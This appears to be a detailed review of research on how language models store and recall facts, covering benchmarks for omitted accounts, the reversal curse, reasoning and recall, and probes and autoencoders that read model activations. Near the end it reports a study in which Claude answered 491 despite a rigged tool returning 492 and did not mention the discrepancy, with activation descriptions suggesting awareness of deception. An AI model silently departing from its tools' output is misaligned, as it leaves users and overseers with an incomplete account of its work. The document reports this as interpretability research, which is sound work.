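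| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents for the majority account | −4.01 | +14.18 | −10.17 |
| Documents for the minority account | +15.13 | −15.41 | +0.28 |

When more documents support the majority account, more models recall the fact, but the additional answers tend to give only that account. When more documents support the minority account, models fail about as often, but more of their answers give both accounts instead of one. In the dam example, another hundred articles with the figure of 300 would help models answer the question but would not lead them to mention 450, whereas a few more articles with 450 might.

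In the earlier example of state censorship, adding majority documents had nearly the same effect as deleting minority ones. Here, extra majority documents are associated with only a small loss in complete recall. The two standard deviations need not be the same size, so the comparison is inexact. But if the relation is causal, filters that remove the last few pages with an unusual account may reduce complete recall more than adding many pages with the usual one.

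The regression cannot show that the relationship is causal. A dispute that attracts many documents on both sides may also have a Wikipedia paragraph that explains it, and the models could have learned from that paragraph instead. The questions also overlap. At least ten of them ask for the death toll of the 1918 influenza, with different pairs of estimates as the answer key, so the 1,094 questions provide far fewer than 1,094 independent pieces of evidence.

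The counts also come from a proxy corpus, because most developers don't disclose what they trained on. Two of the 32 models belong to the Olmo family, whose developers publish their training data, so researchers could count the documents those two were actually trained on. An even better test would be to train two copies of a model on data that differs only in how many documents support the minority account.

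The way the researchers chose their questions limits what the study shows about filters. They found the disagreements on pages that a filter rejects, but kept only accounts that reliable sources elsewhere also support, and the models may well have been trained on those sources. Many of the questions are also about famous people, such as Shakespeare and Mother Teresa, so often only the second account is rare. The design excludes facts that appear only on rejected pages, which is the case where a filter would do the most harm.

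Other research supports the link between how much people write about something and how well models recall it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues found that models' accuracy on a question rises with the number of training documents that mention the entities in it. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The broadest topics had millions of publications and the narrowest fewer than 50. An automated system checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details and scored it from 0 to 1. The scores followed

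quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation in the main group of 16 models, and 74% to 94% within single model families.

In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in publications raised the score by about 0.08. In the Llama family, a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by about 0.22. By these figures, a model would need to be about 2.3 times as large (10^(0.08/0.224)) to do as well on a topic with a tenth of the literature, and about 60 times as large for a topic with a hundred-thousandth of it.

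Narrow topics are also harder because they offer fewer publications to choose from. A model can fill a list of ten with classics when a topic has a million publications, but not when it has 40. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate the number of facts on a topic from how often each appears. A model with a low score may still have learned the facts, since *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that strong models encode rare facts almost as often as popular ones.

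### When leaving out an account is right

Some of the accounts ElephantBench asks for are false. *Blind Men and the Elephant* includes a published question about Barack Obama's birthplace whose answer key lists both Honolulu and Mombasa. An answer that gives only Honolulu is correct but counts as partial recall. The checks confirmed that other sources report each account, and the paper acknowledges that these sources may contain errors or misinformation.

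Other pairs don't conflict at all. For O.J. Simpson's prison sentence, the key lists 9 years and 33 years, the two ends of his sentence of nine to 33 years. Tolstoy's two birth dates are the same day in the old and new Russian calendars. The reported death toll at Columbine High School is 13 or 15, depending on whether the count includes the gunmen. In such cases, an answer with one figure is fine if it explains what the figure means. The best answers about Mother Teresa gave 26 August as the date of her birth and 27 August as the date of her baptism, which she regarded as her true birthday.

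The researchers also sorted the disagreements by cause. Complete recall was highest, at 38.9%, where sources had measured or estimated something differently, as with the pandemic. It was lowest, at 18.0%, where they simply reported different things. In those cases at least one account is often wrong, so some of the omissions may reflect good judgment. A perfect assistant would therefore score below 100% on this benchmark, and Kimi-K3's 52.4% doesn't mean nearly half of its answers lack something a reader needs.

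But some of the omissions are serious. For the massacre at Wounded Knee in 1890, the two death tolls are 153 and more than 300, and an answer that gives only the lower one could leave out half of the dead. After the assassination of Benazir Bhutto, Pakistani officials said at one point that she died of a gunshot wound and at another that she fractured her skull in a fall. None of the 32 models gave both versions, although the change in the official account is a reason for doubt.

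The number of documents that support an account is a poor guide to whether it belongs in an answer. Counting documents would correctly favour Honolulu over Mombasa as Barack Obama's birthplace, but where the state writes most of the news, it would also favour the official number of people displaced by a dam over the villagers' own count. The choice should depend on whether an account rests on independent evidence that has not been refuted, and whether the difference would change what the reader believes or does. A doubled death toll meets the second condition, while a dispute over whether a phone cost four or seven dollars seldom does.

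An answer key could apply this by marking each account as correct, outdated, false or disputed. A grader would then take off points for leaving out a disputed account, but not for leaving out a false one, unless readers are likely to have heard it and need to know it is false.

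## Facts that models store but cannot recall

An ordinary closed-book test doesn't show whether a model that can't name the flooded village never learned the name or just can't recall it. The difference matters because teaching a model a missing fact requires more training text or a larger model, while getting it to recall a stored one may require only a different prompt.

Researchers used to assume that models fail to learn rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues' finding that models are more accurate on questions with more relevant training documents seemed to support this. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second version was much less accurate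 on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. They extrapolated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM, to match human accuracy on questions about rare facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) also linked obscurity to wrong answers, using the popularity of a person or thing as a stand-in for how often the web discusses it.

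The retraining experiment shows that a model can answer questions about a fact only if its training text covered that fact. But a model that gives a wrong answer may still have stored the fact.

### Testing storage and recall separately

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compares facts a model hasn't stored to empty shelves, and facts it has stored but can't recall to lost keys. Its test needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret. The benchmark has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the facts, wrote ten questions about each, and dropped a fact if a web search found more than one valid answer to a question.

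Each fact links a subject to an object that comes later in the article. For example, Oasis (the subject) played their first gig at the Boardwalk club (the object). The ten questions for such a fact are:

- **Two encoding questions.** In the first, the model gets the article's text up to the point where "the Boardwalk" would appear, and has to continue it. In the second, it gets the same text followed by a question about where the gig took place.
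- **Four knowledge questions, without the article.** Two direct questions, worded differently, ask where Oasis played their first gig. Two reverse questions ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.
- **Four multiple-choice versions** of the knowledge questions, each with three plausible wrong options.

Each model answers every question eight times, and a judge model marks the answers. The grade for a question is

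g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

which leaves out partial answers and non-answers. A model encodes a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions.

The researchers asked the knowledge questions both with and without reasoning, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. They tested encoding only without reasoning, because a model that reasons might work out a fact it hasn't stored. They used the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles.

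| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact |
| --- | --- |
| Encoding failure | Can't complete the article, and fails at least one knowledge question with or without reasoning |
| Recall failure | Completes the article, but fails at least one knowledge question with or without reasoning |
| Direct recall | Completes the article and answers all four knowledge questions without reasoning |
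| Recall with thinking | Completes the article, but needs reasoning to answer all four |
| Inference without encoding | Can't complete the article, but answers all four with reasoning, perhaps by guessing that a new Manchester band would start at a well-known Manchester club |

### What the models stored and recalled

The researchers tested 13 models and collected about 4.5 million answers. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for eight of the models.

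| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
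| Gemma 3, 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. Reasoning reduced these failures to 11% and 12%. The real failure rates with reasoning are slightly higher, because the researchers counted facts that a model recalled without reasoning as direct recall, even if it failed to recall them with reasoning.

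Direct recall probably matters most for omissions. Someone who asks for a short history of Oasis doesn't ask about the Boardwalk, so the model has to recall the club's name without a cue. The benchmark doesn't test open requests like this, but a model that fails a direct question about the club seems unlikely to mention it unprompted.

The researchers' figures for the Gemma family suggest that making a model larger increases what it stores and also improves its recall. The 1B model directly recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded, the 4B model 24%, the 12B model 37% and the 27B model 47%. The researchers nonetheless conclude that a larger model doesn't necessarily have better recall. Recall failures made up a larger share of all facts in the bigger models mainly because those models had encoded more facts that they could then fail to recall.

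The researchers compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of about 21 points. So out of 100 rare facts, it directly recalled about 60, had encoded about 35 others, and had not encoded 5 or 6. Rare facts were still 11 times as likely as popular ones to be missing, but missing facts are now a small part of the problem for such models. In the three smallest Gemma models, rarity reduced storage much more, which is closer to what Kandpal and colleagues described.

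Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found a similar pattern in older models by examining the tokens a model rated most probable. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 9.8% of questions about the most common subjects in one database and 5.1% of those about the least common. Yet its top 100 tokens included a match for the right answer on 90.5% and 87.1% of those questions, respectively. The matching rule was very loose, since a token only had to share three consecutive letters with the answer. For example, "utopia" would match "Olympia".

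Their second experiment is more convincing because it measured actual answers. The prompt had allowed models to answer "unsure", and the researchers blocked the tokens for that reply. With those tokens blocked, Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% on the common subjects and from 6.0% to 12.7% on the least common. The option to answer "unsure" had therefore kept the model from giving some correct answers, although blocking it also forces a model to guess when it doesn't know.

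### Questions asked in reverse

Models often fail to recall a fact when a question reverses the order in which the training text presented it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this problem in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one stating that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when a fine-tuned model was given the description, it was no more likely to produce the matching name than a random word.

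Word order in the training text seems to be the main cause of reversal failures. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models trained on facts in both orders answered forward and reverse questions almost equally well. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on many facts in both orders but withheld the reverse order for others. With ordinary next-token training, the models got almost none of the withheld reversals right.

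Coda-Forno and colleagues also tried training that hides some words and makes the model restore them. On the invented celebrities, two versions of this method raised reverse accuracy to 45% and 86%. But if training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, accuracy fell back to zero. Even the successful models appeared to store the two directions of a fact separately, so they seem to have learned each fact twice, once in each direction.

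The leading models do much better on Wikipedia facts, probably because the web states many of them in both orders. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74.0% on reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. Of the facts counted as unknown for the larger models, the models missed 40–50% only on reverse questions and another 15–30% in both directions.

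In multiple choice, however, nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers take this as evidence that models have learned the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

Another explanation is that when Oasis is one of the four options, the model starts from Oasis, recalls the Boardwalk and matches it to the question. This requires only the forward link, so success in multiple choice doesn't prove that the model has stored the reverse link. The separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found fit this explanation, though their models were much smaller and learned mostly artificial facts.

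A model can store information that some questions fail to bring out. Suppose two local newspapers always named a village first and then the dam that had flooded it. A model trained on their articles might mention the dam when asked about the village, but leave out the village when asked about the dam.

### Why reasoning helps with one-step facts

Reasoning surprisingly helps models recall facts even when a question does not require several logical steps, such as where Oasis first played. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the difference between the two directions from 9 points to 2.

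One of three explanations the researchers considered is that reasoning makes answers more varied, so that one of the eight is right by luck. But luck would not explain why the models trained to reason became right more consistently. The larger Gemma models, which were prompted rather than trained to reason, became more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right nearly every time. Models may therefore need special training for reasoning to improve their recall reliably.

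Reasoning might also help a model infer the answer from other facts. If so, it should help with facts the model has not encoded, but it recovered fewer than 20% of those. This doesn't rule out inference, because a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The researchers think reasoning mainly helps a model reach what it has already stored, since the questions need no complex deduction.

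In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions from three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. In all three models, reasoning raised the chance that at least one answer was right, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Reasoning helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, although there were too few complex questions for a firm comparison.

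One possible mechanism is extra computation, since a model does another round of calculation for every token it writes. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The share of correct single answers rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the length made a difference. On the first set, however, the benefit grew only until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

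For example, the model wrongly answered that the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. With reasoning it correctly answered 2018, although it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. Filler of the same length also produced 2018, but a single "Let me think." did not.

The other proposed mechanism is factual priming, in which a model writes down related facts that make the answer easier to recall. Gemini gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. To test whether the list had helped, the researchers removed any statement that revealed the answer and put the remaining facts in the prompt with reasoning off. The model again named Birendra. When meaningless text of similar length replaced the facts,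 it named the seventh king.

On both sets of questions, the extracted facts helped more than filler of similar length. They also provided most of the benefit that reasoning gave when the model made repeated attempts. Extra computation may matter more for single answers. With normal reasoning, Gemini answered 27.9% of one set and 56.9% of the other correctly, only slightly more than with the filler.

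Factual priming resembles the encoding test, in which about 100 words of Wikipedia help the model produce a fact, except that the model writes the context itself as it reasons. Priming may also explain why reasoning helped some models give both accounts of a disputed fact on ElephantBench.

But a model can also prime itself with false statements. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in the model's reasoning. When all the facts were correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time on the first set and 71.1% on the second, compared with 26.4% and 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce more errors at every stage, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

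In a simulation, keeping only reasoning whose facts had passed the check raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second. The method needs a web search, so it is not a way to improve recall from memory alone.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, confirmed the benefit in other models. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, scored 45.2% without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Reasoning raised a much smaller model's score by less than one point. Rewarding GPT-OSS-20B for correct trivia answers raised its score to 70.0%, and it also improved on questions from other sources. Its reasoning became only slightly longer and often just reached the right answer sooner. So reasoning can help recall without looking like a careful argument to a human reader.

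### Scoring, guesses and the choice of Wikipedia

Part of the gap between encoding and recall in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* comes from the scoring. A model is counted as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the article, and the results are independent. It would be counted as encoding 1 − 0.1², or 99%, of the facts and knowing 0.9⁴, or 66%. These figures resemble GPT-5's results, even though this hypothetical model has no particular trouble with recall.

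A model that fails one wording of a question will often fail the other, so real results are not independent and the true effect is smaller. The main conclusions also held at thresholds other than 0.5, but changing the threshold doesn't remove the difference between passing one question and passing all four. A fairer comparison would ask the same direct question with and without the article's text and score both the same way.

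The article's text may also help a model guess. The instructions for choosing facts exclude easy cases, such as "South Africa" after a mention of Johannesburg. But they recommend "tennis player" as the missing phrase after a man's name and the words "is a British professional". A model could get that right even if its training data never mentioned him. If guesses like this are common, the true encoding rate is below 95–98%, and some apparent recall failures involve facts the model never stored.

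The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so the answer usually can't be guessed from the context alone. This is weaker evidence about large models, which are better at guessing. A good check would be to run the encoding test on events that happened after a model's training ended. How often the model filled in the blanks correctly would show how often context alone is enough.

The choice of Wikipedia probably matters even more. Developers value it as training text, and other websites copy it widely, so training data may include many copies of even its least-viewed pages. The name of a village that appeared in two local newspapers is much rarer in that data. According to Badhe and colleagues, failures on rare, specialist and cultural knowledge persist even as models grow. For facts that never reached Wikipedia, the older explanation that models have not learned them may still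 be right.

The test can also miss facts that a model has stored. If neither encoding question elicits a fact, the test counts it as missing, although the model's internal activations might still contain a trace of it.

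## Correct answers that show in a model's internals but not in its output

A model that can neither complete the newspaper story nor name the flooded village when asked might still process the right name differently from a wrong one internally. A model has hidden knowledge if its internal states reveal the right answer better than any of its observable output probabilities do. Researchers look for hidden knowledge with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from the model's internal activations.

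### How to train a probe

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(answer is correct) = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is again an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Fitting w and b to labelled examples is called logistic regression, and it doesn't change the language model.

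To make a training example for the probe, a researcher runs the model on a question followed by the right answer, saves the activations and labels them 1. The same question with a wrong answer is labelled 0. *LUMOS* (2026) takes the activations from the last token, trains a separate probe on each layer and keeps the layer that does best on a development set, which is a set of questions reserved for such choices. The final test must use other facts, because if the training examples included the dam and its village, a high score for the village might only show that the probe had memorised the pair.

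The choice of training answers matters too. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) warn of two problems. If researchers make up wrong answers that the model would never give, the probe may learn to recognise unlikely text. If they use whatever the model answers, the right answers will mostly come from questions that are easy for the model and the wrong ones from hard questions, so the probe may learn to recognise difficulty instead. The team therefore trained only on questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and got a wrong answer to each by sampling the same model at a high temperature until it made a mistake. They used 2,000 such questions, and half as many worked nearly as well. They did not test whether either problem would have changed their results.

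Contrast-consistent search, an early method that Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses no labels. As Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Correctness Is a Direction*, it relies on the logical relation between a statement and its negation. "The reservoir flooded a village" and "the reservoir did not flood a village" can't both be true, so the method searches the activations for a direction that classifies one statement in each such pair as true and the other as false.

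Truth flips between a statement and its negation, but so does whether the government agrees with the statement, and without labels the search can't distinguish the two. There may also be no single truth direction to find. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that what a probe learns about truthfulness carries over only to tasks that need similar skills.

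### Ranking the makers of the Volvo B58

Gekhman and colleagues needed a measure that treats a probe and a model's output alike. For each question they collect many candidate answers and pair every correct one with every incorrect one. Then

K = pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score / all pairs.

A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if K is 1 and 0 otherwise. Both measures depend on the scoring method. An internal score may use the model's activations, while an external score may use only its output token probabilities. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

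The study compared a probe with three external scores. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer when asked the question. The second adjusts this probability for length, because long answers are less probable. For the third, P(True), the researchers show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability that the model says yes.

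One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table gives the scores for six candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model.

| Candidate | Answer probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
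| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", and ranks "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. P(True) does better, but it gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so K is 8/8 and K* is 1.

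K can be perfect even when the probe's scores are low. The probe gave even "Volvo Buses" a less than 50% chance of being correct, and it scored "Volvo" only 0.015 above "BMW Group". As a yes-or-no classifier with a cutoff of 0.5, the probe would have rejected all six answers.

### Results for three models

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about whom a person married, who wrote a book, which label represents a musician and which company makes a product. Such questions usually have one clear answer that is hard to guess. For every question, the researchers took the greedy answer and 1,000 samples. For 64% of the questions, the model didn't produce the correct answer, so they added it from their database. A fourth model marked the candidates as correct or incorrect, and it was more than 99% accurate in a hand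 check of 1,080 judgments.

The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Given the average, that implies about 50% for Mistral. P(True) was always the best external score, and in Llama it came fairly close to the probe. So Llama could often recognise an answer it was unlikely to write, and a user with a candidate answer could ask Llama whether it was correct.

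For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which required that no sample was correct in any wording, that the model gave the true answer a probability below 1%, and that K* was 1. The Volvo question would not qualify, because Gemma did sample "Volvo".

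Luck is unlikely to explain these cases. The researchers' counts imply that each marriage question had more than 200 different wrong answers on average, so a random ranking would seldom put the right spouse first.

### What repeated sampling cannot reach

If a model sometimes gives the right answer, one remedy is to sample many answers and pick the best. The table shows how often this worked, averaged over the three models.

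| Method of choosing the answer | Correct, % |
| --- | --- |
| One random sample | 13.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2 |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 22.0 |
| Sample with the highest answer probability | 22.3 |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the true answer added | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3 |

Choosing answers by probe improved accuracy over greedy decoding by 12% in relative terms, but this was a gain of only 2.5 percentage points and required generating a thousand times as many answers. The samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, and the probe picked it about half the time. When the researchers added the correct answers that were missing from the samples, accuracy rose by about eight points to 32.0%, because the probe picked some answers that the model had never generated.

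More samples would probably not help much. On the questions about authors, the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers collected. An answer with a 0.3% chance would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so most of the missing answers are probably rarer than that. Repeated sampling is poorly suited to finding them, though it works for a fact that appears in one answer in twenty, like the flooded village in the earlier example.

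A large gap in K also doesn't guarantee better answers. Gemma had the largest gap, but using the probe to choose answers raised its accuracy by only 4.4%, compared with 17.0% for Mistral. K counts every pair, so a probe can raise it by improving the order of lower-ranked candidates, while accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first.

When Gekhman and colleagues found that some correct answers never appeared in 1,000 samples, they had also used only one wording per question and told the models to return only the answer. Reasoning helps newer models recall facts, so some of the missing answers might appear if the models first reasoned for a few lines.

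### Difficulty, wording or knowledge

A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting a right answer in its activations. Models get obscure questions wrong more often, so a probe can predict errors just by detecting that a question is obscure. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted whether answers would be correct at most about three percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise.

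In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. On full sets of questions, probes that read the model's own activations did about as well as the best probes that read a different model's. One reason is that models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, with matching results on about 80% of the factual questions.

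When the researchers looked only at questions where two models differed, a model's own activations had a small advantage. They measured it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. On factual questions, the advantage averaged over layers was at most 0.034. Qwen3 32B, the largest model tested, showed it on two of three sets of factual questions. No model showed a reliable advantage on mathematics.

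These findings are less damaging to *Inside-Out*, because K compares answers to the same question. Difficulty is the same for every candidate answer, so it can't explain why "Volvo Buses" scores higher than "BMW". *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) supports this distinction. Once the analysis accounted for difficulty, activations from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions across questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

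However, the wording of the answers does differ between candidates. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had small models write conclusions to logical arguments and predicted which were correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, reached an AUC of 0.947, while a probe of the model's internals reached 0.818. This is largely because the models often failed by writing fragments, which made the errors easy to see.

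The problem is probably smaller in *Inside-Out*, because wrong record labels and spouses look more like right ones. But its probe may still have relied partly on wording. Every right answer in the probe's training data matched the database's spelling exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which produces odder text. The three external scores don't test for this, because they measure only the model's probabilities.

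The probe may also have learned general patterns from its training labels, such as what names of record labels tend to look like, which would help it with new questions. The researchers kept test facts out of the training set, and for questions about marriages they also made sure that nobody in a training question was the answer to a test question. These precautions rule out memorised facts but not general patterns.

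### How much the output already shows

Villuri and colleagues also tested whether apparently hidden answers are really hidden. They gave the very small model Qwen3 0.6B 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from the premises in the prompt. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, so the model's internals seemed to contain a great deal of information that its answers left out.

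Most of what the probe found was also visible in the output probabilities. The model always gave yes a higher probability than no, but usually by a smaller margin when the conclusion was invalid. That margin alone distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Counting an answer as yes only when the margin exceeded a cutoff fitted on other arguments raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it about as much. In the version with 8 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the margin, so the probe's advantage shrank from 0.076 to 0.008.

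A badly placed cutoff can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. The logic test also supplied everything the model needed in the prompt, so it is weak evidence about stored facts. But it suggests that the external scores in *Inside-Out* could have been stronger. The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores used no labels. A few worked examples, or a classifier trained on output probabilities, might narrow the gap. Hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat every external one, but an experiment can test only some of them.

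Other comparisons suggest that activations add some information beyond the output, though often not much. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes consistently identified the right option more often than the models chose it. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to a predictor that already used information from the output raised the AUC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On another task, where the output-based predictor was already close to perfect, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004.

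### Errors that models make themselves

Early probes learned from artificial sentences. A typical false one was that hydrogen has an atomic number of 34. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the results of one such study, with an accuracy of up to 83% for Llama 2 7B. They then made the false sentences more plausible by choosing ones to which the model assigned a high probability. Accuracy fell, but was still as high as 77%.

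The last test used answers the models wrote themselves. The researchers collected ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept the questions that a model got right about half the time, so that each had both true and false answers. Average accuracy on these was 55% to 60%, little better than chance, and adjusting the cutoff did not help.

This is a serious concern for *Inside-Out*, because here too a probe could not succeed just by recognising hard questions. But the two tests differ. Servedio and colleagues used older models and a small neural network instead of a linear probe, dropped very short answers, and tested each probe on questions from a trivia site it had not seen in training. Their probe also had to judge each answer alone, which the Volvo probe would fail to do correctly despite its perfect ranking. Applying K to the trivia answers would show how much of the disagreement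 comes from the scoring.

Some errors may be undetectable by any probe. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true. Errors that come from learned associations produce activations that largely overlap with those of correct answers. "BMW" looks like such an error, but the probe ranked it below both correct answers, so the overlap is not always complete. Still, a false official account repeated on thousands of pages would create a strong association, and a probe might score it as true.

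### Descriptions of activations in words

A probe can only rank candidates that someone supplies. Given a list of every village in a valley, it may pick out the one that was flooded by a dam. It can't produce the name without the list, and it can't reveal that an answer about the dam should have mentioned a village. Newer tools are designed to get around these limits by turning activations into text.

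Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models, called oracles, to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test they fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, ran each model on a sentence that contained only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for open-weight models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. Asking the fine-tuned models directly worked far better, giving the right answer more than 80% of the time. The oracles also guess when they are unsure, because they were not trained to express doubt.

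Anthropic has applied a related method to a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. The method doesn't need labels or a list of candidates.

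In one case, the researchers asked Claude to solve a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal calculations supported this. At the point where Claude wrote its answer, the descriptions also referred to deception and to something being incorrect, which the researchers read as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy.

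The descriptions are less reliable on details, which makes them less useful for finding a missing name. For a text about Korean historical records, one description gave the correct theme but named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust themes more than specifics, and to give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. A description of the dam might correctly mention a displaced community but get the village's name wrong.

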